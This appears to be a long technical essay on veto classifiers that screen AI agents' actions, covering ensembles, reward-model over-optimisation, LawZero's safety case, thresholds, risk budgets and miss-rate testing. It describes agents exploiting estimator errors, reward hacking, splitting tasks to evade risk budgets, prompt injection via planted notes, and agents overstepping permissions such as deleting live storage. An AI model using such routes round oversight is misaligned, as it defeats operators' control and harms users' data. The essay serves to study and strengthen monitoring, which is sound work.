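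Correlation between ensemble members has the opposite effect. If five members have independent errors, averaging their log-odds raises the lowest of the 100 estimates from 0.9% to 3.5%. With a correlation of 0.6 between their errors, averaging raises it only to 1.4%, and an unlimited number of members would raise it only to 1.6%. In the first example, suppose each of five members misses 1% of the variants, and half of those misses are common to all five. Even if the veto blocks a variant whenever any member objects, there is a 39% chance that at least one of the 100 passes.

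Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a bound for this situation. If K is the number of candidates and v is the variance of the ensemble's average error, the selected candidate's score is too favourable by at most

√(2 v ln K)

on average, leaving aside any error that is the same for all the candidates. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises the bound by only 41%. However, the bound assumes that very large errors are rare, as they are under a bell curve. It also assumes that the errors remain unbiased given everything the search has already revealed, and an agent that learns from each refusal may violate that.

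The operator can't find the shared part of the error by comparing the members' outputs. If every member understates the log-odds of harm by 2, their estimates match the correct estimates for an action whose log-odds of harm are 2 lower. Afrin and Shihab prove that disagreement reveals only the errors that members don't share. Measuring the shared error takes outside evidence, such as what happened after the action ran.

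### Experiments with reward models

The closest experiments concern reward models, which score a language model's answers by predicting how much people would like them. Developers use the scores to choose among answers or to train the language model. Choosing the answer with the highest estimated reward is statistically the same as choosing the action with the lowest estimated harm. Past some point, further selection or training may raise the scores while the true quality falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

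The two main studies of ensembles date from 2023 and used models that are tiny by current standards. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a reward model with 7 billion weights in place of human judgement. They trained ensembles of five smaller reward models on its preferences, mostly with 44 million weights each, and in some runs reversed 25% of the preferences to imitate human disagreement. Each ensemble then picked the best of up to 12,500 answers to a question, using one of three rules: the members' average score, their lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement among them.

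With clean labels, all three rules improved the true score of the chosen answers by up to about 30% over a single reward model. With noisy labels, the improvement reached about 75%, but averaging led to over-optimisation, while the two cautious rules did not. When Coste and colleagues trained the language model on the scores instead of picking among its answers, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the original model eliminated it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

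Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using real human preferences for two of their three tasks. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On familiar data the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time on two of the tasks.

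Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining worked better than ones whose members differed only in fine-tuning. The largest of these reward models were used to choose among summaries of online posts, and a still larger reward model scored the choices against the original model's summaries. The choices of an ensemble with varied pretraining scored higher 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for varied fine-tuning and 85.3% for a single model.

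But some errors remained in every ensemble. After training for helpfulness, about half of the language model's answers were lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Training for quality doubled the length of summaries, while training for factual accuracy made them shorter and led them to omit numbers. All the members gave higher scores to answers with these changes, so measuring their disagreement did not reveal the errors. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training had moved the answers far from the data, where all the members made the same mistake.

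More recent work supports the less hopeful view. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a growing ensemble leads to the right behaviour if its members' average is unbiased, and otherwise to behaviour that suits their shared bias. Afrin and Shihab tested five reward models on mathematics problems, with 32 answers per problem from a very weak language model. Selecting answers by the ensemble's average gave a correct answer for 10% of the 120 test problems, although about 37% had a correct answer among the 32. The best single model scored 7.5%, but the difference is too small to be reliable with so few problems. In a separate test, four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

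A model can also do well on ordinary comparisons and still select poorly. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that language models judging research agents were worse at picking one correct run from a group than at comparing two runs. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) explains how a judge can look accurate overall because it tracks which questions are easy, yet be unable to rank several answers to the same question. Similarly, a harm estimator could separate deletions from read-only commands but be unable to tell which of 100 deletions is safe.

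### Staying close to a trusted imitator

Developers can also limit selection by keeping the agent close to behaviour that people already trust. They often train a language model by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, and penalise its KL divergence from a base model trained only to predict what people write. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this protection can fail when the base model is a Bayesian imitator of trusted people.

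Training makes the divergence of the trusted people from the imitator small, so the imitator gives a reasonable probability to whatever they do. But it may also give some probability to things they would never do. If trusted engineers never delete live storage and the imitator does so 0.1% of the time, an agent that behaves exactly like the imitator has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the engineers.

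A Bayesian imitator has good reason to give such actions some probability, because it can't be sure what the engineers would do in a new situation. Take any theory of their behaviour and construct a twin. The twin makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and from then on it predicts whatever earns the agent the most reward. If describing this change takes Δ extra bits, the twin's prior is 2^−Δ times the original's. The two have predicted all past data equally well, so the ratio of their posteriors is also 2^−Δ. Every theory has such a twin. After the event, the imitator therefore gives the reward-seeking behaviour at least about 2^−Δ of its probability, and

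KL(agent ‖ imitator) ≤ about Δ bits

for an agent that switches to that behaviour. This is the total cost for the agent's whole lifetime, however long it continues. If the reward and the event are both simple to describe, Δ may be small. More training data helps very little, since it only makes the simplest event that has yet to happen slightly more complicated.

To test part of this argument, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral played the student and also served as the base model. Another model scored how positive the student's replies were, and the agent earned more reward for higher scores. The agent had a total divergence budget of 10 or 20 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

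With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent used little more. With a budget of 10 nats, the agent did this less consistently. In comparisons of paired transcripts, GPT-3.5 rated the base model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and above the 10-nat agent's 85%.

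A budget of 10 nats allows behaviour with a probability of about one in 22,000 under the base model. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence, so the agent was probably further from real teachers than from their imitator. The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory, because the proof concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that nobody can compute, not a model like Mixtral. Silence was also simple for reasons unrelated to its reward. Still, an operator shouldn't rely on a divergence penalty to keep an agent's proposals similar to the commands used to test the veto.

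Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the average with a cautious imitator built on the credible-set rule. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any theory in the set, and the leftover probability is its chance of asking a human for help. If the set contains the true theory, the imitator never makes an action more likely than the trusted people would, so an agent that stays close to the imitator stays at least as close to those people. Nobody has found a practical way to build such an imitator. Where a catastrophe is possible, the researchers are reluctant to endorse an ensemble as a substitute without a strong argument that it covers every relevant peak of the posterior.

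### Comparing the remedies

The simplest change to an ensemble veto is to use its members' highest harm estimate instead of their average. The table gives the typical lowest estimate among 100 variants that each have a true harm probability of 10%. Each member's log-odds errors have a standard deviation of 1 and are independent across variants.

| Veto rule | Members' errors independent | Members' errors correlated at 0.6 |
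|---|---|---|
| One member | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Average of five | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| Highest of five | 7% | 2.5% |

The highest estimate looks much better than the average only because it adds caution to every action, including harmless ones. With independent errors, it puts a randomly chosen action with a 10% risk at about 26%. If the operator added the same caution to the average, the lowest of the 100 estimates would be about 10%, rather than the 7% that results from using the highest estimate, because an average varies less than a maximum. Averaging with a stricter threshold is therefore better when the members are equally reliable and their errors follow a bell curve.

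This may be why the experiments disagree. Eisenstein and colleagues found the most cautious rule worse than the alternatives overall, and none of the other five rules that Afrin and Shihab tried reliably picked better answers than the plain average. The cautious rules did clearly better in Coste and colleagues' tests with noisy labels. They should help most when one member detects a danger that the others miss, such as shared storage. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) describes language models quickly finding answers that get undeservedly high scores from some members of an ensemble but not all, and a worst-case rule would catch those.

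Limiting the number of proposals is easy and has better support. With three tries instead of 100, the probability that a harmful variant passes falls from 63% to 3%, and the lowest estimate typically rises from 0.9% to about 4.6%. Repeated refusals are also evidence that a task has no safe solution. Suppose that half of the agent's proposals are safe for 90% of tasks, and the other 10% have no safe solution. The veto allows every safe proposal and 1% of harmful ones. If the first proposal passes, it is harmful with probability 1.2%. If the tenth passes after nine refusals, that probability is 53%, because by then the task probably has no safe solution.

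*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found the same pattern when language models kept writing programs until one passed a set of tests. Passing programs were more often wrong when they took more attempts, and once wrong programs carried a penalty, further attempts soon did more harm than good. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts checked mathematical answers that had passed an automatic test and found more errors among those that took more attempts. These results support Anthropic's rule of calling a human after three refusals in a row.

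Running the same estimator again does not replace a limit. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives an example in which 60% of wrong answers each have a 75% chance of passing a check, and the rest each have a 5% chance. A single check accepts 47% of wrong answers, but a majority vote over many checks accepts 60%, because wrong answers that usually pass one check almost always pass the vote.

Limiting the agent's proposals does little if it has already learned from a huge number of verdicts during training. The 2023 experiments suggest that training on an estimator's scores is riskier than using them to choose among answers. Coste and colleagues' cautious rules were enough on their own for choosing, but not for training. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, training moved the language model much further from its starting point, and in some runs the larger model's scores fell while the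 training reward rose. These results are a good reason to keep the veto's verdicts out of training, although neither study tested training on a veto's verdicts.

Keeping the verdicts separate helps only if the veto's errors differ from those of the model that scored the agent in training. Eisenstein and colleagues found that when one reward model picked an answer, other reward models with the same pretraining also overrated it, while those with different pretraining rated it significantly lower. The veto should therefore start from a different pretrained model. Developers can also reintroduce selection by testing many versions of an agent and releasing the one that the veto blocks least. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) avoids a similar bias when comparing prompts by choosing the best prompt on half of the test data and measuring its performance on the other half.

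Retraining the estimator on selected actions addresses its errors. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) shows that a model can have a very low average error on past data and still mislead anyone who optimises against it, because its errors are concentrated in cases that were rare until an agent began selecting them. If actions given a 0.9% chance of harm actually cause harm 10% of the time, labelling 50 of them should reveal about five harmful ones, where the operator expected fewer than one. Experts or an isolated test system should supply the labels, since waiting for real damage would defeat the purpose of the veto.

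The operator should label a random sample of allowed actions, as well as those on which the ensemble's members disagree, because disagreement doesn't reveal errors the members share. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which choosing examples by disagreement trained reward models no better than choosing them at random. There is little direct evidence on how well retraining the estimator counters the agent's selection of actions that pass the veto. Coste and colleagues trained their reward models only once and left open whether ensembles would help as much with regular retraining. After each round of retraining, the agent's search also begins to favour actions that exploit the new estimator's remaining errors. Afrin and Shihab's bound doesn't cover an agent and an estimator that keep adapting to each other.

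## Setting the threshold and the error margin

The right threshold for vetoing an action depends on how wrong the estimates can be and how much harm each kind of mistake does. The size of the errors comes first because it rules out some thresholds.

### How an error margin works

LawZero's 2026 safety case, by Bengio and colleagues, contains a simple rule for this. Let Q be the estimated probability of harm and P the probability under the exact posterior, and suppose the two almost always differ by at most δ. (This δ is the size of an error, not the failure probability in the credible-set bound.) Then, almost always,

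if Q < threshold − δ, then P < threshold

so the veto should approve an action only if its estimate is more than δ below the threshold. With a threshold of 10% and an error of two percentage points, the veto approves estimates below 8%. With a threshold of 1% and the same error, the estimate would have to be below −1%, so the veto could never approve anything, even reading a file.

Two points is optimistic, because the approximations that need less compute were off by 10 to 14 points on average on CIFAR-10, and a margin has to cover errors larger than the average.

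But a fixed number of percentage points is a crude margin for rare events. An estimator that puts the chance of harm from reading a file at 0.001% is unlikely to be wrong by two percentage points. If the operator knows that the estimated odds are wrong by at most a factor of three, then with a 1% threshold they can approve any action whose estimated risk is below about 0.34%. That factor is hard to establish, because 1,000 actions with a true risk of 0.3% would include only about three harmful ones.

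According to the safety case, more computation makes δ smaller, but the case gives no way to measure δ and leaves a separate estimator of the error to future work. It does treat "the posterior probability of harm is below 1%" as a mathematical statement that the data make true or false. An operator could therefore use the predictor to estimate the probability that this statement is true, and widen the margin if the estimate is only 60%. But the same network produces both estimates, so if it never learned that a company's backups are on the same storage as its data, it will probably be too confident in both.

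A consistency check can at least show that the error is large. By the law of total probability, the exact posterior's answer for the PocketOS deletion is the weighted average of its answers under "test only" and "shared". Suppose an estimator gives 5% when queried directly, but the weighted average of its answers under the two hypotheses is 27%. The exact posterior can't match both figures, so at least one of them is wrong by 11 points or more. LawZero's training method penalises such inconsistencies. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether current language models avoid them without that training when they have to infer the hidden possibility from evidence in the prompt. It cites earlier work in which models broke even simpler rules, such as that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. Passing the check would prove little about an estimator's accuracy, because its answers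 can be consistent with each other and still be wrong.

Bengio and colleagues assume that the share of queries with a large error shrinks to zero as training continues. But if 100 in a million actions are harmful, an estimator can be accurate on 99.99% of queries and still be wrong about every harmful action. The assumption is about the queries that will arrive in use, including those from an agent that searches for weak spots, so nobody can confirm it by testing on queries that the agent did not choose.

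### Comparing an action with doing nothing

The veto in the safety case limits how far an output may raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p / (1 − p)), above their level if the system withholds it. It blocks the output when

log-odds of harm if released − log-odds of harm if withheld ≥ α

where α is a limit that the operator chooses, unrelated to the α of the credible set. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor gives the procedure a 55% chance of working, and estimates that telling the user so has a 30% chance of causing harm. The system therefore returns no prediction. If the user could learn the same thing elsewhere, the risk of withholding would also be close to 30%, and the veto would release the answer. For an agent, the comparison would be between running a command and not running it.

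Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.72. The table shows what α = 1 allows from different starting points.

| Risk if withheld | Risk at which the veto blocks | Added risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 2.7 in a million | 1.7 in a million |
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 0.17 points |
| 30% | 54% | 24 points |

This makes the veto extremely strict about rare harms and lax about likely ones. A command that adds a one in 10,000 risk of data loss to a baseline of one in a million raises the log-odds by 4.6, so the veto blocks it. An α of 9.2 would allow risks of up to about 1% from that baseline, but almost any risk from a baseline of 30%. Strictness about rare harms makes sense when the harm is a pandemic, but much less when it is a lost log file.

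To avoid infinite log-odds, Bengio and colleagues raise any probability below a small number ε to ε before converting it, which makes the rule less strict. If ε is 0.01%, a rise from one in a million to one in 10,000 counts as no rise, and with α = 1, the veto blocks an action only when the risk reaches about 0.027%. Because ε determines how the veto treats rare harms, an operator should choose it as carefully as α.

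The comparison also combines two errors, so if each estimate can be wrong by 0.5 in log-odds, the difference can be wrong by 1. With α = 1, the veto could then safely release only outputs that seem to lower the risk. Errors that affect both estimates equally cancel out, but a mistaken belief that backups survive a deletion does not, because it lowers only the estimate for deleting.

### What the main theorem says

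The safety case's main theorem is about whether training might produce a predictor that keeps approving harmful outputs. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind its own veto would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set total, compared with never releasing anything. They measure this increase using the exact posterior.

Now take all the predictors that training could start from and group them by their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and let C be the most by which training multiplies that share within a group. Then

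P(training yields a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous at any loss level, and training makes dangerous ones at most 1,000 times as common, the probability is at most one in a million. This bound holds because the dangerous share of each group is at most C × R at any point in training, and an average over the groups can't be higher. The theorem would be very useful if someone could show that C and R are small, but according to the paper, nobody can compute either one in practice.

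Its argument for a small R is that serious harm needs many errors in the same direction. For example, a predictor might guard a mental-health chatbot, and a harm might require it to approve the wrong reply 100 times with each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make any given one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. The argument for a small C is that training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers, so training has no signal that leads towards the dangerous predictors.

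This calculation fails when predictors share a blind spot. Suppose 1% of predictors have failed to learn that a user's growing dependence on the chatbot is a warning sign. Each of them makes all 10,000 errors, so the dangerous share is 1%. None of them has a hidden goal, and they make the same errors only because they all lack the same piece of knowledge.

Bengio and colleagues say their number is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. They count predictors with such a blind spot as dangerous, whatever the cause. This keeps the theorem true, but it makes R, and therefore the bound, at least 1%. Their better reply is that a blind spot should raise the training loss, because the loss penalises every departure from the posterior and the training must include a minimum share of questions about harm.

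However, the penalty may be tiny. An estimator that puts a 1% risk at 0.1% loses only about 0.014 in average log-likelihood. In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their argument weakens if the harmful errors lie in directions where the loss hardly changes. Errors about rare harms are likely to lie in such directions. Training can also make a blind spot more common across networks. A random network has learned nothing about backups, whereas a partly trained one may have learned that backups usually survive but not yet the exceptions. Similarly, all the reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues studied learned to overrate the same features of an answer.

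The paper suggests testing the claim that R is small by searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none wouldn't confirm it, because the search might have missed them.

### What the safety case excludes

According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a public summary of the paper, the argument does not cover deliberate misuse, larger agentic systems built around the predictor, or isolated honest mistakes. The paper's advice for honest mistakes is to use conservative margins and to abstain when the error may be large. This is reasonable, but the operator still has the problem of measuring δ.

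The theorem doesn't cover adversarial queries either. For these, Bengio and colleagues rely on how they prepare the data. The predictor treats an unverified sentence only as a record that somebody wrote it, not as a fact, so a message to ignore all previous instructions is evidence about its author rather than an order. This should help against the planted note that calls live storage a test copy, since the predictor has to account for why someone would write it. It should help less against an input altered to exploit the network's errors, like the altered digits that Bayesian networks misclassified. Bengio and colleagues also accept that an attacker might corrupt the program that labels the data.

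The last exclusion is an inadequate posterior. The theorem uses the exact posterior to measure danger, so it doesn't cover harms that the posterior misses. The paper argues that its hypotheses include any causal model that someone can write in language, mathematics or code, which covers every known scientific theory. It adds that rigging the training data towards a particular harm would be difficult, and that this is very unlikely to happen by accident. But a finite dataset may still lack the relevant fact. If no record mentions that PocketOS's backups share the storage, even the exact posterior may underestimate the risk.

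Someone also has to define the harm. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition able to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, but that the definition needn't be perfect, since it affects only the veto and not how the predictor learns. But the veto is what an operator needs, so flaws in the definition still matter.

### Whether anyone has tested a trained predictor

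As of December 2026, LawZero does not appear to have published results from a trained predictor. Its July summary of the safety case proposes experiments but reports none. Its research page includes a study of whether language models can detect noise added to their internal signals, which is a different question. Bengio told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in April 2026 that the project needed more computing power and a lot of engineering over "the coming year or two".

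Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reports that LawZero had grown to about 40 people by July and that its immediate goal was a guardrail it could attach to existing models. The staff had not decided on an eventual product, but one possibility was to build the method into other companies' models.

Under that plan, the safety case may not cover the first product. The paper's predictor does not start from a pretrained language model, because such a model has already learned from text that mixes facts with claims. Bengio and colleagues say that fine-tuning an existing model with their method could still provide evidence about the method's advantages. The demonstration Be Giant describes as planned for 2027 could therefore show that the method improves a veto's accuracy without showing that the theorem's conditions hold.

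### Choosing a threshold from costs

Without a guarantee, an operator can still choose a threshold by comparing costs. Let F be the cost of blocking a harmless action and M the cost of a miss. If an action has harm probability p, allowing it costs p × M on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p) × F. The two are equal at

threshold = F / (F + M)

If wrongly blocking a command wastes $5 of an engineer's time and a lost database costs $100,000, the threshold is 0.005%. For a lost test file worth $50, the threshold is about 9%. The operator should therefore set a separate threshold for each kind of harm. A single threshold of 1% is right only for harms that cost 99 times as much as a false alarm.

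The formula requires accurate estimates. At a threshold of 0.005%, an error of even a hundredth of a percentage point can lead to the wrong decision. An operator whose estimator is less precise than that can instead try several thresholds, count the misses and false alarms at each, and add up the costs. The table shows this calculation for a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. The rates are invented, and a false alarm again costs $5.

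| Setting | Misses | False alarms | Total cost at $100,000 per miss | Total cost at $1 million per miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No veto | 100 | 0 | $10 million | $100 million |
| Catches 80%, 0.1% false alarms | 20 | about 1,000 | $2.0 million | $20 million |
| Catches 95%, 1% false alarms | 5 | about 10,000 | $550,000 | $5.05 million |
| Catches 99%, 10% false alarms | 1 | about 100,000 | $600,000 | $1.5 million |

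At $100,000 per miss, the strictest setting is slightly worse than the next strictest, because its extra false alarms cost more than the four misses it prevents. At $1 million per miss, the strictest setting is clearly the best. The method needs a reliable count of misses, which is hard to get when harm is rare.

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the veto blocks about 10,000 harmless actions along with the 95 harmful ones, because harmless actions are so common. Fewer than one blocked action in 100 is harmful. If a human spends a minute reviewing each block, the reviews take about 168 hours.

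People do this kind of work badly. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of harmful actions. If the reviewers of these 95 harmful actions did the same, they would approve 82, and misses would rise from 5 to 87. Reviewers who know that a veto has flagged a command may be more careful. Still, an operator who plans to send every blocked action to a human has to include the reviewers' mistakes in the miss rate, and may find that a less strict veto, which raises fewer alarms, prevents more harm.

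Comparing the harm of a catastrophe with that of a false alarm is a poor way to set the threshold. Bengio says in the interview with Wiblin that even a 1% chance of something going "really, really bad" is unacceptable to him. If a catastrophe is ten billion times as bad as a false alarm, the formula gives a threshold of one in ten billion, and no estimator can distinguish a risk that small from one 1,000 times higher. For harms like these, denying the agent the relevant tools is safer than relying on an estimate each time it tries to use them.

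### Risk that accumulates

A threshold for single actions doesn't limit the risk of a long task. If each of n actions has an independent harm probability p, the probability of at least one harm is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With a 10% risk of harm at each of 25 steps, as in the exploding bandit, the cumulative risk is 93%. With a 0.01% risk at each of 1,000 steps, it is still 9.5%. To keep the cumulative risk over 1,000 steps below 1%, the operator would need a threshold of about 0.001% per step.

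Such a low threshold leaves most of the allowed risk unused, because many actions carry almost none. A risk budget is more flexible. The operator sets a total for the task, say 1%, and the veto subtracts the estimated risk of each action it approves. Suppose an agent reads 400 files at 0.001% each and then runs a migration at 0.3%. That leaves 0.3%, so the veto blocks a deletion with an estimated risk of 0.5%, though it would have allowed the same deletion at the start. The probability of at least one harm can't exceed the sum of the individual probabilities, even if the actions affect one another, as long as each estimate accounts for what has already happened.

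Errors use up the budget too. With an error margin of 0.1 percentage points per action, a budget of 1% allows at most ten actions, however safe they are. If the errors are independent and as often too high as too low, they partly cancel over a long task and a smaller margin is enough, but errors from a shared blind spot add up. The credible-set rule adds a further risk, because a 95% guarantee allows a 5% chance that the true theory drops out at some point, which is five times the whole budget.

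The log-odds veto needs a budget even more, because it measures each rise from the current level of risk. With α = 1, ten outputs that each raise the log-odds by just under 1 can take the risk from one in a million to about 2%, and 14 can take it to about half. An agent could therefore pass the veto while attacking a software project through a series of small steps.

Bengio and colleagues recognise the problem. Their definition of a dangerous predictor uses a limit on the total rise, separate from α, and they say that someone must check or assume that even the exact posterior would stay within it. They suggest dividing the total among the outputs in advance or keeping a running budget, but leave the details to future work. They also mention resetting the budget after each episode, which is risky if an agent can split a job into several tasks or hand parts of it to other agents, each with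 a new budget. A budget for each thing at risk, such as one customer's database, would be harder to evade, because every task that uses the database would draw on the same total.

### When blocking causes harm

So far, blocking an action has only caused delay. But stopping an agent halfway through a database migration may corrupt the data. Suppose that continuing has a 3% chance of losing data and stopping has a 20% chance. A veto with a fixed threshold of 1% would stop the migration and make data loss almost seven times as likely.

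The safety case assumes that withholding an output is the cautious choice, and says that other situations need a separate analysis and a conservative default action. The cost rule extends to them easily. If h is the harm probability of an action and F the cost of switching to the fallback, the veto should allow the proposed action when

h(proposed action) − h(fallback) < F / M

With the earlier costs, the right-hand side is 0.005%. The migration should continue because its risk is 17 percentage points lower than the risk of stopping. If the agent could instead pause safely and take a backup, with a 0.1% risk, the veto should require the agent to do so.

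This rule uses the difference in probability, whereas LawZero's veto uses the difference in log-odds. At $100,000 per loss, a rise from one in a million to 2.7 in a million increases the expected cost by 17 cents, and a rise from 30% to 54% increases it by about $24,000. A veto with α = 1 treats both rises alike. The difference in probability is therefore the better measure for harms with a known price. Log-odds have an advantage when the harm is too severe to price and any large relative increase is a reason to stop.

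Both comparisons give the agent a way to weaken the veto. If the agent starts an operation that is dangerous to interrupt, stopping becomes riskier, and later steps can pass a veto that would have blocked them at the outset. The operator can limit this by applying the veto to the whole operation before the first step, including the risk of having to stop midway.

The fallback needs as much preparation as the threshold. At PocketOS, if the hosting company didn't answer the agent's question about the storage, the agent could disconnect the storage for a week before deleting anything. Any live system that depends on the storage would fail immediately, but the data would survive and an engineer could reconnect the storage. An outage is still a harm, so the estimator has to rate the disconnection too, with a threshold that reflects the lesser harm. Operators should write and test such fallbacks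 in advance and keep the list short, because an agent that can invent its own has more chances to find an action whose risk the estimator underestimates.

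## Measuring how often the veto misses harm

An operator has to measure the miss rate on harmful actions like those the agent will propose in use, because average calibration error doesn't show how often the veto misses them. Suppose a veto with a 2% threshold reviews 10,000 actions and every estimate is below the threshold. The veto then allows all 10,000, including any that are harmful.

| Kind of action | Actions | Average estimate | Harmful actions expected | Harmful actions found |
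|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading files | 9,000 | 0.01% | 0.9 | 0 |
| Editing files | 900 | 0.2% | 1.8 | 0 |
| Deleting storage | 100 | 1% | 1 | 10 |

The estimates differ from the observed frequencies by an average of only 0.12 percentage points, yet the veto misses all ten harmful actions. The gap is nine points for deletions, but they make up only 1% of the log.

Once the veto is in use, the operator can't easily count its misses either. If the veto blocks an action, nobody learns whether it would have done harm, and if the veto allows one, the harm may go unnoticed. Experts can label a sample of the allowed actions, but a small sample gives only a rough estimate. Suppose they label all 200 actions rated just below the threshold and one in 50 of the rest. If they find three harmful actions in the first group and one in the second, the estimated total is 3 + 50 = 53, and 50 of those come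 from a single labeled action.

### How many harmful cases a test needs

If the true miss rate is r, the probability of seeing no misses in n independent harmful test cases is (1 − r)^n. This falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. A test with no misses therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below about 3/n.

| Miss rate to rule out | Harmful cases needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
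| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| One in a million | about 3 million |

A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so ruling out 0.1% would then take about 4,700 cases.

These counts include only harmful actions. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, the operator would have to search about 30 million ordinary actions to find 3,000 cases. Fewer harmful cases are needed if the aim is to limit missed harms per action. At the same base rate, a 1% miss rate means one missed harm per million actions, so 299 harmful cases can support that limit if the base rate is right.

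The cases also have to be independent. Anthropic commissioned a test of prompt injection, in which text that the agent reads is written to take control of it. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running with the veto. If the attempts were independent, the success rate would be below about 0.4%. But the testers tried 72 scenarios ten times each, and if all ten tries at a scenario had the same result, the bound would be about 4%. The test is also weak evidence about the veto, because only 0.09% of attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded without it.

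### Why the choice of test cases matters

Developers often write harmful test cases because they can't find enough real ones. OpenAI tests the safety of Auto-review, the veto in its coding tool Codex, on partly synthetic data because its internal traffic contains too few dangerous cases. But the measured miss rate depends heavily on which cases the developers write.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a secondary account, describes a stress test of Anthropic's veto. The researchers built 128 scenarios from four chores, such as cleaning up old code branches and cancelling jobs, and deliberately placed things the agent was allowed to change next to things it wasn't. A language model labelled the resulting 253 actions, with human checks. The table compares the result with Anthropic's own figures.

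| Harmful cases | Number | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research's synthetic attacks | not given | 7% |
| Dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real cases in which the agent overstepped | 52 | 17% |
| Stress test with ambiguous permission | 142 | 81% |

Miss rates ranged from 5.7% to 81% across the tests. The mix of cases matters more than the differences between versions of the veto, which are unlikely to explain so wide a range. If nine in ten harmful actions resembled the testers' commands and one in ten resembled the stress test, the overall miss rate would be 18%.

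Even the real cases are a selected sample. Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed. Apollo, an AI safety company, chose its attacks to find weaknesses, and Anthropic warns that the 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic. The 7% figure was 12% before Anthropic strengthened the veto. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

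A better posterior would not have caught some of the misses, because those actions never reached the classifier. To save time, Anthropic's system lets the agent read files and edit the project without consulting the classifier. BestHub gives a miss rate of 70.3% for the actions that did reach it, which implies that 51 of the 115 misses in the stress test did not.

### Estimating misses too rare to sample

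No operator can collect 3 million independent harmful cases, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate rare failures with fewer. Wu and Hilton estimated how often random inputs make a small language model output a particular token, which is a word or piece of a word (*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, 2024). They ran the model about 4.3 billion times to establish the true probabilities, which were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method they tested was limited to 65,536 runs. For a veto, the corresponding rare output would be "allow" in response to a harmful command.

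One approach, importance sampling, draws more of the inputs that are likely to cause the failure and then corrects for having done so. If p(x) is the probability of a command x in use and q(x) its probability in the test,

miss rate = average over commands drawn from q of [p(x) / q(x)] × miss(x)

where miss(x) is 1 if the veto allows the command and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose one harmful command in 100,000 contains an unusual script, and the veto misses 40% of those and no others. A tester who puts the script in half of 1,000 test commands should see about 200 misses. Each counts for 0.00001 / 0.5, or 0.00002, so the estimated miss rate is 200 × 0.00002 / 1,000, or four in a million, which is correct. But if the tester never thinks of the script, the estimate is zero.

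Wu and Hilton's alternative extrapolates from the network's internal signals. It splits the signals from each run into two parts and recombines parts from different runs, so 65,536 runs give about 4.3 billion combinations. The method can estimate the probability of a failure that never occurred in the test, but only by assuming the two parts are independent.

Importance sampling did better in Wu and Hilton's comparison, but they first adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to true probabilities, which an operator would not have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison on the same models without that adjustment. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often returned zero, while recombination tended to overestimate. When the scoring penalised underestimates heavily, recombination beat Parulekar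 and Liu's own, less biased method. An operator judging a veto should probably prefer recombination too, because underestimating missed harm is the more serious error. These results come from models with one to four layers and single-token outputs, which are much simpler than a harm estimator that reasons about a company's servers.

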